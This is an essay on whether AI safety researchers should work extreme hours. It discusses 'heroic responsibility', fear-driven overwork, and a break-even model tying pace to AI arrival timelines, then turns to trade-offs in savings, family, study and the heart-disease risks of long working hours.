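The speech is about follow-through. Suppose a safety researcher finds that her company's tests missed a dangerous ability and files a report. Her formal duty may end there. If she takes heroic responsibility, she checks a few days later whether anyone has read the report, and if nobody has, she brings it to someone who can delay the launch. This might take her two hours. A colleague who stays until midnight every night finishing his assigned tasks, but never asks whether they make the model safer, falls short of Harry's standard even though he works longer than she does.

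Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008 in *Trying to Try*, one of several of his essays on LessWrong's list. He warned that people who set out to "try" may settle for being able to tell themselves that they tried. His advice was to aim at results, and he didn't specify how many hours to work. But the list also includes *Shut up and do the impossible!*, and a tired 22-year-old could easily take the whole collection as a demand for more effort.

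When LessWrong users argued about the idea in November 2025, one pointed out that there are countless problems nobody will ever solve. If a problem becomes a person's job whenever nobody else will solve it, then all of these are that person's job, which is absurd. Others answered that people choose which problem to take on, and only then become responsible for every part of it. One added that this responsibility includes recognising when a plan has failed and giving it up, and that it doesn't permit anyone to break ordinary moral rules. These limits are sensible, but Harry doesn't mention them in his speech. He is also a fictional character, and Yudkowsky need not agree with everything he says.

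### How it turns into overwork

Suppose a researcher believes that each extra hour of her work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. With about eight billion people alive, each hour would save 0.008 lives on average, and 1,000 hours of overtime a year would save eight. Spending three hours at dinner with friends instead of working would mean saving 0.024 fewer lives. If she also counts the people who might live in later centuries, that number has no obvious upper limit.

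She could go to dinner if she thought a colleague would do the work. But she has learned that someone else being in charge is no excuse, and she has seen other people drop important tasks. So she stays at her desk, and the same reasoning applies at midnight and on Sunday.

The weak step is the assumption that the extra hour helps. Like Shlegeris's 60-hour candidate, she achieves less in total if tiredness lowers the value of her average hour far enough. This is true whether eight lives or eight billion are at stake, because the stakes multiply both what she loses through tiredness and what she gains from overtime. High stakes can justify giving up a great deal of private happiness for a small improvement in the outcome, but they don't determine whether working another hour would produce one.

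Harry's own rule gives her a reason not to overwork. If she works until she collapses and the project then fails, the rule doesn't let her excuse the failure by saying she gave everything she had. Someone responsible for an outcome has to look after whatever it depends on, including her own health and judgment. She also needs to train a colleague who could replace her, which many people who feel indispensable never do.

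This answer protects less free time than it seems to. If tiredness cancels only part of the gain from overtime, she still gets more done by working late. She would then need a different reason to go home, namely that she is entitled to decide how much of her life to give. One participant in the 2025 discussion took this view, writing that it's fine to care about yourself and that heroic responsibility is for the cases where you do want to go all out.

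If people can only take on heroic responsibility by choice, an employer can't assign it to them. Another user described one case in which someone tried to impose it. By his account, a friend had made credible threats of suicide and told him that it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He called heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that situation, and said he got out only by deciding that it was her job to fix her own life. He didn't know whether he would have left sooner if he had never heard of the idea, but said it wouldn't surprise him. When a reader asked whether the responsibility still counted as heroic if someone else pushed it on him, he replied, correctly, that Harry's words leave no room for that exception.

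### The people who stepped in

Defenders of heroic responsibility often cite E. D. Morel, who worked for a British shipping company in the 1890s. He noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and brought back rubber, and he worked out that the rubber was being taken from people there by force. Nobody had asked him to investigate, but he made it his mission to expose the abuses. Oskar Schindler, a wartime factory owner, could have justified looking after only his business, but he saved about 1,200 Jews. Yudkowsky belongs on this list too, whatever one thinks of his conclusions. When he began warning that advanced AI might kill everyone, no company or government had a department for the problem, and he has spent his career on it.

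These cases show that waiting for the responsible institution can be a terrible mistake, but they give little evidence about working hours. Morel's decisive contribution was to notice something odd in his company's trade and refuse to drop it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, needed a few minutes of good judgment.

They are also cases that people remember because the hero was right. The LessWrong user Dumbledore's Army makes this objection in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025). Martin Luther King took responsibility for a national movement and Osama bin Laden for global jihad, though each could have decided it was not his job. Campaigners for new housing and the neighbours who will do whatever it takes to block it also take responsibility in this way. Dumbledore's Army asks readers to judge the goal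 before they praise the determination. Likewise, a researcher's 80-hour week is no evidence that her project is good.

A commenter on that post said that he judges people by how hard they seem to be trying to do what is right, and sees that effort as a sign of moral strength even when they fail. Many people probably feel this way. But colleagues can see how late someone stays much more easily than whether she chose the right problem, so in a community that admires effort, long hours become a way to prove that one cares. *Pain is not the unit of Effort* (2020), by a user called alkjash, counters this tendency and has the most votes of any essay on LessWrong's list.

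### Whether anyone else can be trusted

Harry tells Hermione that McGonagall won't be responsible for what happens. One critic thought this unfair to McGonagall, because Harry knew she was intelligent and well meaning, and he could have told her everything he knew about the bullies and why he was worried. A defender answered that heroic responsibility allows a person to trust others, but if they fail she must conclude "I was wrong to trust you this much" and can't simply blame them. On that reading, working out whom to rely on is part of the job, and a researcher who does everything herself because a colleague once missed a deadline has neglected it.

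Heroic responsibility can do more harm when many people adopt it. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, a critic imagined 100 people who could each solve 1% of a problem, and so solve all of it together. If each instead tries to solve the whole problem and gets 0.01% of the way, together they solve only 1%. The figures are invented, but the critic also described how this could happen. People may take on more than they can handle, leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs will fix everything, undervalue management and maintenance, or cut corners that turn out to matter. They may also talk themselves into a gamble by giving it a 1% chance of success when the real chance is closer to one in a million.

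The speaker whose talk was under discussion disagreed. He had never met anyone who refused a job because it would not solve everything. He thought people who take too little responsibility do far more harm, though it is harder to see because it comes from what they fail to do. Most rich people, for example, do little about poverty or the risks of AI, he said. The critic replied that his own advice was only for effective altruists, and the speaker agreed that people who already put impact first can go overboard. Neither had measured how often people take too much or too little responsibility, but both may be right, since a billionaire who has never thought about the problem and a safety researcher who hasn't taken a day off in months need opposite advice.

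A similar distrust may operate between AI companies. One LessWrong user has argued that heroic responsibility, or something like it, helped bring about the race to build superintelligence, because each company can tell itself that it must get there first to save the world. Another doubted this and thought most of the companies' leaders wanted power more than responsibility. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. But according to Benton, his peers at Anthropic feared that less conscientious people would take over if they stopped, which is similar to the researcher's reason for skipping dinner. If staff at every company reason this way, the safety benefits of their overtime may partly cancel out, because each group is hurrying to stay ahead of the others.

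In 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a looser division of labor. He thought no central authority could plan AI safety work and assign tasks. He expected a few people to be willing and able to take responsibility for the whole problem, and thought the rest should find parts that suit their skills and level of commitment. That gives most people a stopping point, but not the few who take on the whole problem.

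### Sidekicks

A nurse from Ottawa who had joined the rationalist community wrote in 2014 that she did not want to be a hero. She wanted to find someone whose work she believed in and make sure that person succeeded, as Samwise does for Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*. She suspected that the community's talk of heroes drove away people like her, and she had thought of leaving because others kept telling her that she owed it to the world to be more ambitious. Her post drew more than 200 comments, including one in which Yudkowsky endorsed her outlook and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes.

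She also wished she could take some rationalists to her intensive care unit, where people cooperate by default because they have to. At the end of a shift, a nurse hands her patients to a colleague and goes home. The patients' lives are still at stake, but nobody thinks she has abandoned them. Another commenter argued that patients' health should never depend on one person choosing to be a hero, and that the remedy is better habits and teams. In AI safety, the equivalent would be shared notes, a second person who understands each experiment, and a manager who notices when someone has not been home. Small organisations often lack these, so someone there who feels indispensable has more reason to feel that way than a nurse would.

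Being a sidekick does not by itself prevent overwork. The nurse admitted that she was always tempted to put too much of herself into a project, and compared it to accepting every overtime shift and ending up at 70 hours a week. One reader worried that self-described heroes would exploit self-described sidekicks. She replied that, in her limited experience, leaders more often had the opposite motive. A friend of hers offered a better safeguard by pointing out that Samwise isn't blindly loyal and stands up to Frodo when Frodo is ruining the mission. An assistant who can challenge her boss's plan can also refuse to overwork.

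### Fear as fuel

Some people keep working because they are afraid to stop. Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 and left in 2018, writes that by then he had been trying to save the world for many years. In 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug" and tried to quit all at once.

He explained the comparison in 2022. In his account, an addiction begins with a feeling that a person can't bear. The person finds something that distracts them from it without removing the cause, and turns to it whenever the feeling returns. Alcoholics use drink, and he thought some rationalists used intense thinking about the apocalypse. The danger might be real, but the fear also made life so thrilling that even the garbage at a workshop seemed to bear on humanity's survival. At other times he collapsed into despair. His worst period was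 2015 and 2016, and he says it took a breakdown and a brush with suicide to make him stop.

If he is right, advice to rest will fail for some people, because the unbearable feeling comes back on a free afternoon and they work to drive it away. Such a person would work more when she was more distressed, whether or not there was anything useful to do. She might be able to tell whether this is true of her on a quiet weekend with no deadline near. If she feels worse the longer she is away from her desk, the needs of the project are probably not the main reason for her hours.

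Valentine's evidence is his own life and what he saw in people around him, and he said he had no statistics on how common the pattern was. One reader said the advice would have helped them tremendously, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another said they had often brooded about AI strategy as an escape, and made real progress only after learning to stop. But one reader who expected AGI to wipe out humanity said their experience was nothing like Valentine's, and a second agreed. More testimony from either side would be much weaker evidence than the experiment another reader suggested, which was to give the same research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and one calm, and see which made more progress.

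Valentine also proposed a test. If someone's body is reacting as if to an emergency but their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, he wrote, they are not seeing reality accurately. A reader countered with the example of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless she finds the five-digit code that opens her door. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second would take almost 28 hours, so she should start now even though no single minute matters much. Another reader replied that Valentine meant a pounding heart and the urge to fight or flee, which would not help her enter codes. Both points seem right, since the prisoner has good reason to work very long hours but no reason to panic. However, like Salamon's homeowner with a mortgage, she knows exactly what will save her.

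Other readers objected to the idea that people must deal with their fear before they do anything useful. One thought that almost all the good work in history had come from people who were still coming to terms with their emotions, and several warned that working on one's traumas can become an endless project too. Valentine said he didn't want everyone to be fully healed first, but he did think there was basically no point in working on AI risk until a person had dissolved this particular fear, or could at least notice it and keep it from driving her decisions. He based this on personal experience, which is weak support for such a strong claim.

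His later *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which proposed a date for reconsidering the community's focus on doom, focuses more on what could replace the fear. When he joined the rationalists, people were excited about becoming wiser and spreading sanity, and he thinks nothing replaced that hope once it faded. He wanted people to describe a future they would like and aim for it. He compared this to offering a toddler a colourful whisk when taking away a toxic marker, because it is easier to look at something else than to stop looking. The speaker on the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar remedy: he wanted more heroic responsibility, but thought that generosity and compassion, which he cultivated through meditation, would sustain people for longer than guilt or fear. A reader who had meditated for years said it had not transformed him, and warned that people who took up the responsibility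 without the joy might burn out.

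## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the best pace

The case for sprinting depends on how much time a researcher has before advanced AI arrives, whatever her motive for working hard. Salamon conceded that extreme hours would probably be better if a project's staff mattered for only a year or two, but neither she nor Shlegeris calculated when a slower pace becomes better. A simple model can calculate that point for two imaginary researchers. Its rates are invented, so it is mainly useful for showing which assumptions change the answer.

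### The break-even point

The steady researcher produces 1 unit of work a year and leaves the field at rate *a*. The sprinter produces *g* units a year, where *g* is more than 1, but burns out for good at rate *b*. Both researchers' work stops mattering at rate *h*, perhaps because AI has taken over the research or escaped human control. Each of these is a hazard rate, the chance per year that something happens if it hasn't happened yet. If *h* stays constant, the work will matter for another 1/*h* years on average, so a rate of 0.5 means two years.

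Suppose the work stops mattering at rate *h*, a steady researcher leaves at rate *a*, and a sprinter leaves at rate *b* but produces *g* times as much per unit of time. Each researcher keeps producing until she leaves or the work stops mattering, so her output ends at the sum of those two rates. The steady researcher's expected total is 1/(*h* + *a*) and the sprinter's is *g*/(*h* + *b*). The sprinter's is larger only if *h* is greater than (*b* − *ga*)/(*g* − 1).

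Suppose *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.35. If AI never arrived, the steady researcher would last 20 years on average and the sprinter just under three, with even odds of burning out within two. If sprinting raises her output by 50%, the break-even rate is 0.275/0.5, or 0.55, so sprinting produces more if the expected time left is under about 1.8 years. With a 30% gain, the limit falls to about 1.05 years, and with 10%, to about four months. The gain from longer hours therefore matters as much as the forecast, and people disagree about it just as widely.

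Forecasters usually give a median. If the rate is constant, the median is shorter than the average time left, because a few very long waits pull up the average. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that her work will stop mattering within 18 months has an average of about 26 months left. By this model, she should not sprint, even if sprinting raised her output by 50%.

Shlegeris's discount rate on labor, the rate at which a researcher's work loses value as more people join the field, adds to *h* in the same formula. Suppose a researcher expects AI to take over in four years on average, a rate of 0.25, and crowding cuts the value of her work by about 26% a year, a rate of 0.3. The total, 0.55, is the break-even rate for a sprinter who gains 50%. Growing skill lowers the total. If it offsets crowding, as Salamon expected, only the 0.25 remains, and four years is much too long to justify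 this kind of sprint.

### What a burnout costs

The calculation so far assumes that a sprinter who burns out never returns. Suppose instead that she returns after six months and resumes her old pace, and that the steady researcher's rarer departures also last six months. If sprinting raises output by 30%, the sprinter's long-run output is 1.3/(1 + 0.35 × 0.5), or about 1.11 units a year, and the steady researcher's is 1/(1 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.98. The sprinter now produces more whether AI arrives in two years or in twenty.

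| Extra output while sprinting | Sprinting wins if burnout is permanent and the expected time left is under | Long-run yearly output if a burnout costs six months (steady researcher: 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 years | 1.28 |
| 30% | 1.05 years | 1.11 |
| 10% | 4 months | 0.94 |

The answer changes because the arrival date mattered only by determining how much working time a burnout took away. A researcher who never returns loses all the time that was left, which might be ten years. If she returns after six months, she loses at most six months, however distant AI is. The limits in the table's middle column are also the longest a sprinter can be away per burnout and still match the steady researcher in the long run. With a 30% gain, the limit is 1.05 years. With a 10% gain, it is four months, so a sprinter who is away for six months per burnout gets less done than the steady researcher.

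Some people who burn out probably return within months, and others never do. With a 30% gain and an expected ten years left, sprinting is worse than a steady pace if more than about 6% of burnouts are permanent. With three years left, the threshold is about 23%. Two people with the same timeline can therefore disagree about sprinting because one is thinking of a friend who took a summer off and the other of a friend who left the field.

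Shlegeris's candidate is a special case, because her steady output in the field is zero and any sprint beats it.

### Errors, colleagues and the final months

In the model, a tired researcher's work is as good as a rested one's, but there is reason to doubt this. In the Interconnects essay *Burning out*, a researcher who works on the Olmo language models writes that working too hard pushes him toward narrower approaches, and that he gets worse at spotting technical dead ends as he burns out. This is one person's account, but even a small effect could matter. If a sprinter produces 50% more but a tenth of her output is useless, her real gain is 35%, and the limit falls from about 22 months to 15.

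Long hours could harm or help colleagues. Someone who burns out leaves others to finish her experiments, and if her hours become the norm, people who burn out faster than she does may start working them too. But she may also finish a tool early and so speed up everyone else's work.

The basic model also gives every year equal weight until the work stops mattering. If the final months matter most, being well enough to work then has extra value. Suppose sprinting raises a researcher's output by 50% and the expected time left is one year. Sprinting is comfortably ahead in the basic model, but it gives her a 74% chance of still being at work at the end, against 95% at a steady pace. Sprinting becomes the worse choice if being there at the end is worth more than nine months of ordinary work. A researcher who expects most of her career's value to come from the final months should value being there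 at more than that.

The totals include only research, so lost work is the only harm from burnout in the model. Burnout can also harm the rest of a person's life, which matters when she is deciding for herself.

### A spread of dates

A constant hazard rate only roughly approximates what forecasters believe. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the evidence is too weak to support any single date, and that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that even Kokotajlo, whose timelines are among the shortest, has a wide range, with a 10% chance of arrival within nine months, a median of four years and a 90% chance within 14 years. These figures apparently refer to a more capable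 system than the Automated Coder. Ord's own median for AI that could take over the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

One of his reasons is that experts who have studied the question for years still disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong, though they often know things she doesn't, such as how earlier waves of automation affected employment.

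A wide range of possible arrival dates weakens the case for sprinting, because sprinting gains little if AI comes soon and loses a lot if it comes late. In the earlier example, the sprinter has a 30% gain and any burnout is permanent. If the work stops mattering after one year, she produces 1.10 units on average and the steady researcher produces 0.98. If it stops mattering after four years, she produces 2.8 and the steady researcher 3.6, and after 12 years, she produces 3.7 and the steady researcher 9.0. Someone who thinks the date is either one or four years away would have to be at least 87% sure of one year for sprinting to produce more on average.

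So much depends on the later dates that it matters how seriously forecasters mean them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, worried that AI Futures Project's staff had modelled fast scenarios in much more detail than slow ones. He also wondered whether the later dates reflected a real technical obstacle or something like a war that destroys civilisation. A researcher who burned out in 2028 would lose many useful years if AI was hard to build, but fewer if a war would have ended her work early anyway.

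It may still make sense to give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. If AI arrives soon, few people may be working on the problem and the danger may be greater, so each person's work might matter more. Forethought uses the term "leverage" for the impact a strategy can be expected to have if AI arrives at a given time. In the example with two dates, suppose the researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that AI arrives in one year and a 75% chance that it arrives in four. To justify the sprint, a unit of her work would have to matter about 20 times as much if AI came in one year as it would if AI came in four.

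Forethought gives little reason to expect a multiplier that large. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives the field more time to raise money, train people and understand the problem, though governments and other funders may have done much of the work by then. Preventing an AI takeover also does more good if society has a good chance of handling what follows. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated that a future without takeover would be 29% and 54% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, largely because a faster transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. On those estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

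Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that bar. It advises funders to focus on arrival dates nearer 2035, and people whose work would improve the future after AI takeover has been avoided to focus on dates around 2045. These estimates are uncertain, and Forethought says that making them on a different day could easily have put the 2027 case first. Even then, early dates would deserve only somewhat more weight, which could reasonably change which project a researcher picks but is far less than 20 times the weight.

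One AI safety researcher who replied to Ord accepted the wide range of possible arrival dates but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years at about 25%, and expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late. Others add that long-term work can wait, since there will be time for it if AI comes late. Like Lintz's, these arguments are more about which project to choose than how many hours to work.

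### Which work to do first

In 2014, surveyed experts put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040. That year, Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project about when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He argued that direct work is usually worth more when the danger is close, because it is hard to foresee which work will be useful far in advance. A researcher who studies a distant danger may pick the wrong problem or solve one that others would have solved anyway.

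Other work gains from an early start. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, and a skill learned early is useful for more years. Recruits can bring in others, so Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages that extra staff can't do in parallel, though he was least sure how much that mattered.

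He found it quite plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early. A 30% gain from overtime is minor by comparison.

Commenters objected that a movement needs real research to attract good people, and that trying things teaches lessons that planning can't. Both objections have become stronger since 2014. Researchers can now experiment on systems that show some of the feared behavior, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to postpone direct work. Nearsightedness still applies to detailed plans for the 2030s, when the leading companies and governments may be different.

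Ord has more recently argued that slow projects are often still worth doing despite the risk that advanced AI arrives early. As Wiblin (2026) summarises his reasoning in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a five-year project might lose 20% or even half its expected value because AI could arrive first, yet still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, a group for people who pledge part of their income to charity, which gained more than 10,000 members over about 17 years.

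Such a project also needs its founder to stay. At the model's rates, the steady researcher has a 78% chance of still being at work after five years, and the sprinter has a 17% chance. If the project can't survive without its founder, sprinting puts it at far more risk than early AI does.

### Choosing a pace and revising it

A researcher choosing her hours should start by estimating when her own work will stop mattering. Ord complains that many forecasts describe when companies could build advanced AI if nothing got in the way. Her pace should depend on when they will actually build it. If governments agree to a two-year delay and she can use that time, she should plan for two more years of work.

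A researcher can compare her options at several possible arrival dates, including a late one, instead of planning around the median. Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. Similarly, the researcher could choose a project that would produce a useful result by spring, while working hours she could sustain through five more like it. In an interview, Ord called it a race that could be a sprint or a marathon, and warned that everyone sprinting now just because it could be a sprint "may not be the best thing to do". He doesn't think this permits anyone to slack off.

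He also thinks individuals don't need to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is working on each. An organisation could apply this to working hours by letting people sprint if they gain a lot from it and have recovered quickly in the past. But the person who sprints bears most of the risk, so she should decide.

Regret is a poor guide to choosing a pace. Wiblin notes in his summary of Ord's views that people dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't make the decision wrong. Likewise, someone who kept her Sundays free and then saw advanced AI arrive in 2027 might regret not working more, but that wouldn't make her decision wrong either.

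Most news about timelines should not change her hours. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions", and someone who changed her schedule with each revision would spend a lot of effort adjusting. If her estimate falls from six years to five, it is still above every limit in the table. A fall from three years to one might put it below at least one limit, and so might evidence that a company is about to hand its research over to AI.

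Time passing without advanced AI is not a reason to speed up. Suppose a researcher gives a 25% chance that her work stops mattering in one year, 50% in four years and 25% in twelve, for an average of five years and three months. If her work still matters after the first year, the remaining possibilities are three and eleven more years, and the average rises to five years and eight months. The median falls from four years to three, but she should expect to need her health for longer than she did at the start.

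She may learn more from her own results than from the forecasts. She can work longer hours for a month and count what she finishes. If she gains only 10%, she can stop, because at the model's rates a gain that small would justify a sprint only with about four months left. She learns much less from a good month about her risk of burning out, since even the sprinter in the model has a 97% chance of getting through the first month.

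## Savings, relationships and health as things given up

The break-even model leaves out what a researcher gives up outside work. Whether a sacrifice is worth making depends on whether she could undo it if AI came late, and on whether it produces any extra safety work. Some sacrifices are hard to undo and produce little or no extra work.

### Retirement savings

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among those who say they don't save for retirement. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article by Wong (2025), he said that "we've run out of time" to build adequate safeguards. Kokotajlo and Lifland told Wong that they had already lengthened their timelines to superintelligence, but in 2026 they moved their forecasts for an Automated Coder earlier. Such forecasts could change many more times in the roughly 35 years before a 30-year-old retires.

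Economists have a standard account of why someone with short timelines would save less, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). If AI makes everyone much richer, an extra dollar in 2050 will add little to anyone's life, and if AI kills everyone, it will add nothing. People who expect either outcome want to spend now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to get them to lend. Yet inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

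However, low interest rates may not mean that investors expect AI to come late. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero.

In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca gives a reason to save more. A household's wealth when AI arrives may determine its share of what AI then produces. If AI arrives early, savings could become worthless through extinction, unnecessary through shared abundance, or more valuable if only people with capital benefit.

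Suppose a 30-year-old researcher normally saves $10,000 a year, earns 5% a year after inflation, and stops saving for four years. If savings become worthless in 2030, she will have had an extra $40,000 to spend before then. If AI comes late, she will have about $205,000 less at 65, in today's money, than the roughly $950,000 she would otherwise have had. She can make this up by saving about $2,800 more each year from 34 onward. If her employer would have added 50 cents to each dollar she saved, the loss is about $308,000.

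How much she should save also depends on whether a dollar is worth more to her at 30 than at 65. Economists often assume that doubling a person's spending always adds the same amount to her wellbeing. On that assumption, someone who would otherwise save 10% of her income should save about 7% if there is a 30% chance that her savings will be worthless, and about 5% if the chance is 50%. The figure falls to about 1% only when the chance reaches 90%.

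For a safety researcher who will retire in about 2061, the decision to save depends on the chance that her savings will be useless by then. Someone who doubts that AI will arrive by 2030 might still think that chance is quite high. But one critic of the case for saving less cited a rule from card games that a losing player should assume the cards that could still save her will come. By the same reasoning, the researcher should plan for the futures she is working to bring about, in which people survive, and in many of those she will need a pension.

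### What the money buys

Giving up pension savings helps AI safety only if the money goes to something useful, such as freeing time for work. At $25 an hour, $10,000 a year pays for 400 hours of cleaning, cooking and errands. A researcher who works for half of the freed time and rests for the other half gains 200 hours of work, or five 40-hour weeks. A flat close to the office can also save time, but a larger flat on the same street only gives her more space.

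Savings can also protect the quality of her work. Someone with six months of living costs saved can leave an employer whose plan she no longer believes in, or spend a few months on an idea nobody will fund. A person who distrusts long-term forecasts could therefore pay less into her pension and keep more in an ordinary account. She may lose a tax advantage, but she can withdraw the money whenever she needs it. Borrowing at credit card rates makes little sense while she has savings, even if she is sure money will soon be useless.

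### Relationships and children

Postponing children can allow far more safety work than emptying a pension account. Suppose a researcher takes six months off to have a baby and then works ten fewer hours a week. Over four years she loses about 2,900 hours, more than a third of what she would have worked at 40 hours a week. If she expects her work to stop mattering after those four years, that is a serious reason to wait. Some people also hesitate to bring a child into a world they think may end, and others hope that if AI goes well, better medicine will let them have children later.

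But this sacrifice is among the hardest to undo. Fertility falls with age, and the date she is waiting for may keep moving. Under Halstead's forecast for an Automated Coder, a 33-year-old who decides late in 2026 to wait for it has a 40% chance of still waiting at 36 and a 20% chance at 41. A partner who wants children loses those years too, and he may never have agreed with the forecast.

The economic argument for spending money early also applies to time with other people. Someone who expects the world to end in 2030 and puts off a relationship until 2031 is, by her own forecast, giving it up, though she may still think the extra work is worth it. A short timeline is a reason not to put off pleasures that take little time from work, such as dinner with friends.

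Salamon is "actively not excited" about people shelving their romantic and reproductive goals because of AI. She suspects that setting aside their deepest personal goals damages their ability to care about anything. If so, the 2,900 hours might be worth less than they seem, because the researcher working them would care less whether the project still made sense. Salamon called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. She bases it partly on her own experience and on watching others, and it is not an argument that people who never wanted children should have them.

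A relationship also takes up much less working time than a baby. Ending a relationship frees evenings, but the researcher gets more safety work done only if she uses them productively. She may also lose the person who shares the cooking and notices when she is unwell.

### Leaving university

Some students have given up or interrupted their degrees. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because, she told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* relays the interview, in which she also said she expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. She went to work with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The blog post *No Fate But What We Make* reports that Adam Kaufman left his physics and computer science studies at Harvard to work at Redwood Research on preventing AI systems from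 deceiving people. The post calls this a "dropout wave", but two named students are weak evidence of one.

*MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports an argument from Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, that if AI will automate a student's career by the end of the decade, each year at college shortens that career by a year. Suppose a student with two years left has a job offer for autumn 2026. If AI takes over the work in autumn 2030, leaving college now gives her four years in the field instead of two. If it takes over in 2046, she gets 20 years instead of 18, a gain of 11%, but works all of them with less training.

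The case therefore depends heavily on the date, but also on whether the student has a job offer, since without one she may spend the two years looking for work. Leaving university is easier to reverse than postponing a family, because many universities let students take leave and come back. A student should find out her university's terms for leave before she goes.

### Heart disease and stroke

The best-known figures on the health effects of long working hours come from *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021), a study for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. Pega and colleagues estimated that working 55 hours or more a week caused 745,194 deaths in 2016, about 347,000 from heart disease and 398,000 from stroke. About 488 million people worked these hours. They had a 17% higher risk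 of dying from heart disease and a 35% higher risk of having a stroke than people who worked 35 to 40 hours. The researchers judged the evidence too weak to estimate deaths from working 41 to 54 hours a week.

Both illnesses are uncommon among people of working age, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. *Long working hours and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke* (Kivimäki, Jokela and colleagues, 2015) combined 25 studies that followed more than 600,000 people, for an average of 8.5 years for heart disease and somewhat less for stroke. The studies recorded 4,768 cases of heart disease in 5.1 million person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) and 1,722 strokes in 3.8 million. *Long working hours as a risk factor for atrial fibrillation* gives comparable figures for an irregular heartbeat that can itself lead to a stroke. Multiplying each rate by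 the added risk shows roughly how many people long hours would harm if they were the cause.

| Illness | Cases per 10,000 people a year | Added risk at 55 hours or more | Extra cases per 10,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 9.3 | 13% | 1.2 |
| Stroke | 4.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 12.4 | 42% | 5.2 |

If 1,000 people worked 55-hour weeks for ten years, about three more of them would develop heart disease or have a stroke, and about five more would develop atrial fibrillation. The numbers should be lower for researchers in their twenties, who rarely have these illnesses. Devex's *WHO, ILO warn about health risks of working 55 hours or more* notes that most of the deaths in the global estimate were among people aged 60 to 79 who had worked such weeks between the ages of 45 and 74.

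### Whether the hours are the cause

No study has randomly assigned people to long or normal hours to test the effect on heart disease. People who work 55 hours a week may differ from others in ways that researchers can't fully correct for, and Virtanen and Kivimäki (2018) wrote in *Long Working Hours and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* that "we cannot be confident about causality". When they added data from a large Danish survey, the increase in stroke risk associated with long hours fell from 33% to 21%. In the Danish data alone, people who worked at least 55 hours had slightly fewer strokes than people who worked standard hours, though the difference could have been due to chance. A separate review, *Work Exposures and Development of Cardiovascular Diseases*, rated the evidence on strokes and related disease "inadequate".

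The health risk of long hours may also depend on the kind of job. In the better studies that Kivimäki and colleagues combined, long hours were associated with more than twice the risk of heart disease among people in low-status jobs, but with no higher risk among people in high-status jobs. Rugulies (2024) suggests in *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* that what happens during working hours may matter as well as their number. Most AI safety researchers resemble the high-status group, and many choose their own projects, so the average figures for heart disease probably overstate their risk. The difference by job status appeared only for heart disease, so it is less reassuring about stroke.

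### How long the harm takes

Pega and colleagues assumed that about ten years pass between long hours and disease, citing a large French study that found more heart disease and stroke ten years after people worked long hours, but not sooner. On that assumption, a researcher who works 60 hours a week from 2026 to 2029 faces most of the added risk in the late 2030s. If AI kills everyone in 2030, the damage to her arteries never matters, and if AI brings much better medicine, doctors may be able to repair it. A short timeline is therefore a fair reason to worry less about this harm, but not about burnout or lost sleep, which can ruin her work before AI arrives.

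It is unclear how much three years of long hours damage a person's health. Pega and colleagues counted anyone who worked 55 hours a week in any single year of a ten-year window as exposed for the whole window, because they thought the disease may continue once it has begun. Their estimate of deaths fell substantially when they instead used the hours each person worked in most years. Virtanen and Kivimäki found no evidence on whether cutting hours later reduces the risk.

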